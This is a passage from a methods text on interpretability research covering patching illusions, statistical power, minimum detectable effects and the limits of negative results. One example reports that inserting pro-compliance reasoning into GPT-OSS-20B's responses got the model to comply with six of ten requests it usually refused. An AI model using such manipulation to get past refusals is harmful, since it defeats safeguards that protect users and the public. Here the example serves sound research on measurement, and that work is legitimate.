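| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Direction (1, −1, 0) | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

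Patching the direction (1, 1, 0) works as well as patching h₃. The two runs differ along this direction because of h₁, and the patch turns that difference into a change in h₂, which affects the output. A search for directions that change the output could therefore select one that combines an irrelevant signal with a pathway the network never uses.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They trained a direction in one layer's 3,072 internal activations. The layer then compresses these activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. Patching the direction reduced the model's margin for the right name by 46.7 per cent, whereas patching the whole layer slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that the compression discards, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent, although the removed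 part had no effect alone.

They also reported that a direction trained in the main stream of activations passing between layers kept most of its effect after the same kind of removal. It reduced the margin by 127.5 per cent, compared with 140.7 per cent before the removal. Other experiments on the mechanism also supported this direction, so the illusion is no reason to reject every learned direction.

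According to Sutter and colleagues, a 2024 reply by Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that such illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating directions, and that they depend on the definition of causality. The small network partly supports the second point. Its hidden state always lies on one line, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the coordinates would make (1, 1, 0) the carrier of the signal and h₃ part of the supposed illusion. They argue that the same relabelling in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components. Whichever definition is right, the difference between the results of patching one direction and patching the whole layer still needs an explanation.

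Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that when a researcher divides a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. In the small network, h₃ changes the output by 4, the direction (1, 1, 0) by 4 and the direction (1, −1, 0) by −4, for a total of 4. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts has the opposite sign.

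A training objective that keeps rewarding larger effects will select parts of a model's state that have a larger effect when patched than the whole state does. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. In six small models, patching directions trained with a standard objective changed the verdict on film reviews 2.0 to 4.8 times as much as changing the input did. Training the directions to match the effect of changing the input removed most of the excess, and this held across fourteen models.

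Their work extends the warning to many more models and locations, but it changes the explanation, because most of the excess comes from the training objective. A large excess also doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. Makelov and colleagues' successful direction had a larger effect than the whole state (140.7 against 123.6 per cent), and they had also trained it to maximise its effect.

### Whether the test could have detected an effect

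The failures so far concern tests that accept claims they should reject. When a test finds nothing, that is evidence only against effects large enough for it to detect.

Suppose a researcher removes the weekday feature in n prompts and measures how far the score for the right day falls. If the falls have a standard deviation of s, their average has a standard error of s/√n. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, the average counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured average will fall short half the time. For an 80 per cent chance of detection, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable effect is therefore

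MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × s/√n = 2.8s/√n.

With s = 0.40 and 64 prompts, the standard error is 0.05 and the MDE is 0.14. A real effect of 0.06 would produce a significant result only about 22 per cent of the time, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence against it. Halving the MDE to 0.07 would take four times as many prompts.

Reblitz-Richardson recommends calculating the minimum detectable effect (MDE) before running an experiment. In one set of patching experiments with 23 pairs of prompts, the MDE for a measure of refusal was 0.0238. Patching the full activations changed that measure by 0.0833, and patching three random dimensions changed it by 0.0005. The result for the random dimensions makes a large effect unlikely, but a real effect of 0.01 could easily have gone unnoticed. If the variance stayed the same, detecting an effect of 0.01 would take about 23 × (0.0238/0.01)², or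 130 pairs.

The MDE is a poor way to compare two effects, because effects that differ only slightly can fall on opposite sides of it. One of the early conclusions in Reblitz-Richardson's programme rested on such a comparison, using 11 pairs. A direct comparison with 23 pairs supported only a weaker conclusion.

Sometimes no practical sample is large enough to detect an effect. Llama-3.1-8B already refused between 83 and 100 per cent of the requests in the test, so a patch meant to increase refusal could barely raise the rate. A calculation from saved data showed that no practical number of extra prompts would help. The same patch consistently changed the model's moral judgements, which showed that the patch worked and the problem was the choice of outcome.

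Small counts can be equally misleading. Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning in favour of compliance into GPT-OSS-20B's responses to seven requests that the model normally refused, and it complied with none of them. A model with a true compliance rate of 35 per cent would still have a 5 per cent chance of refusing all seven (0.65⁷), so the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is about 0.35. In a later series that used progressively stronger arguments, the strongest led the model to comply with six of ten such requests. The first result therefore applied only to the arguments used in that test, although it had suggested that the model's refusals were fixed.

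### Why a failed control supports only "not established"

Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, if a positive result fails its control, the researcher may say only that the experiment has not established the claim. The failure applies only to the intervention, site, strength and outcome measure tested. The model might still use the variable through another direction, a non-linear representation or components that the experiment left out.

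The rule also limits claims of success. Passing the control is necessary, but the researcher must also show that the real and null edits were of similar size and that the experiment changed only the variable named in the claim.

Eftekharizadeh's study shows why the restraint is necessary. In the experiment that copied activations from the answering run into the explaining run, the effect specific to the cued option was indistinguishable from zero, but the confidence interval allowed an effect about 2 per cent as large as that of changing the cue itself. The experiment could not have detected an effect as small as the one another intervention had on Qwen3-8B, which was about 0.01 per cent. In simulations, the main test had a 97 and 94 per cent chance of detecting the expected effect for two of the models, but 86 per cent for Qwen3-8B, below the target of 90.

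A claim that an effect is absent needs stronger evidence. The researcher has to decide in advance what range of effect sizes would be negligible, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that range. The test should also detect a positive control whose effect is near the limit of that range. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the kinds of intervention the researcher tried.

### Extending a failure to another kind of criterion

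The failure of one family of criteria does not refute or validate another. CKA's insensitivity to the map is not evidence that intervention tests are sound, and interventions along learned directions can mislead for unrelated reasons. A theorem about unrestricted alignment maps is not evidence against ablating a fixed component, because that ablation involves no map. Google DeepMind's negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks do not settle whether a particular feature has the effect that its label implies.

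If two criteria ignore the same information, a researcher can prove that one criterion's failure extends to the other. For example, CKA's score does not change when a wrong map replaces the proposed one, and any other score shown to have this property fails in the same way. Without such a proof, the researcher has to test the second criterion on nulls designed for its own weaknesses and on known positives, using systems that other people built and thresholds fixed in advance.

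This also applies to the finding that ablation supported only 45 per cent of enriched features in small Pythia models. To extend it to larger models, researchers would need positive controls that work there, and the existing controls failed on Pythia-410M. To extend it to circuits, they would need to collect circuits that pass a faithfulness test and measure how many also pass a separate test of what their components do. If few passed, they would still need circuits with known roles to find out whether the second test was missing real effects.
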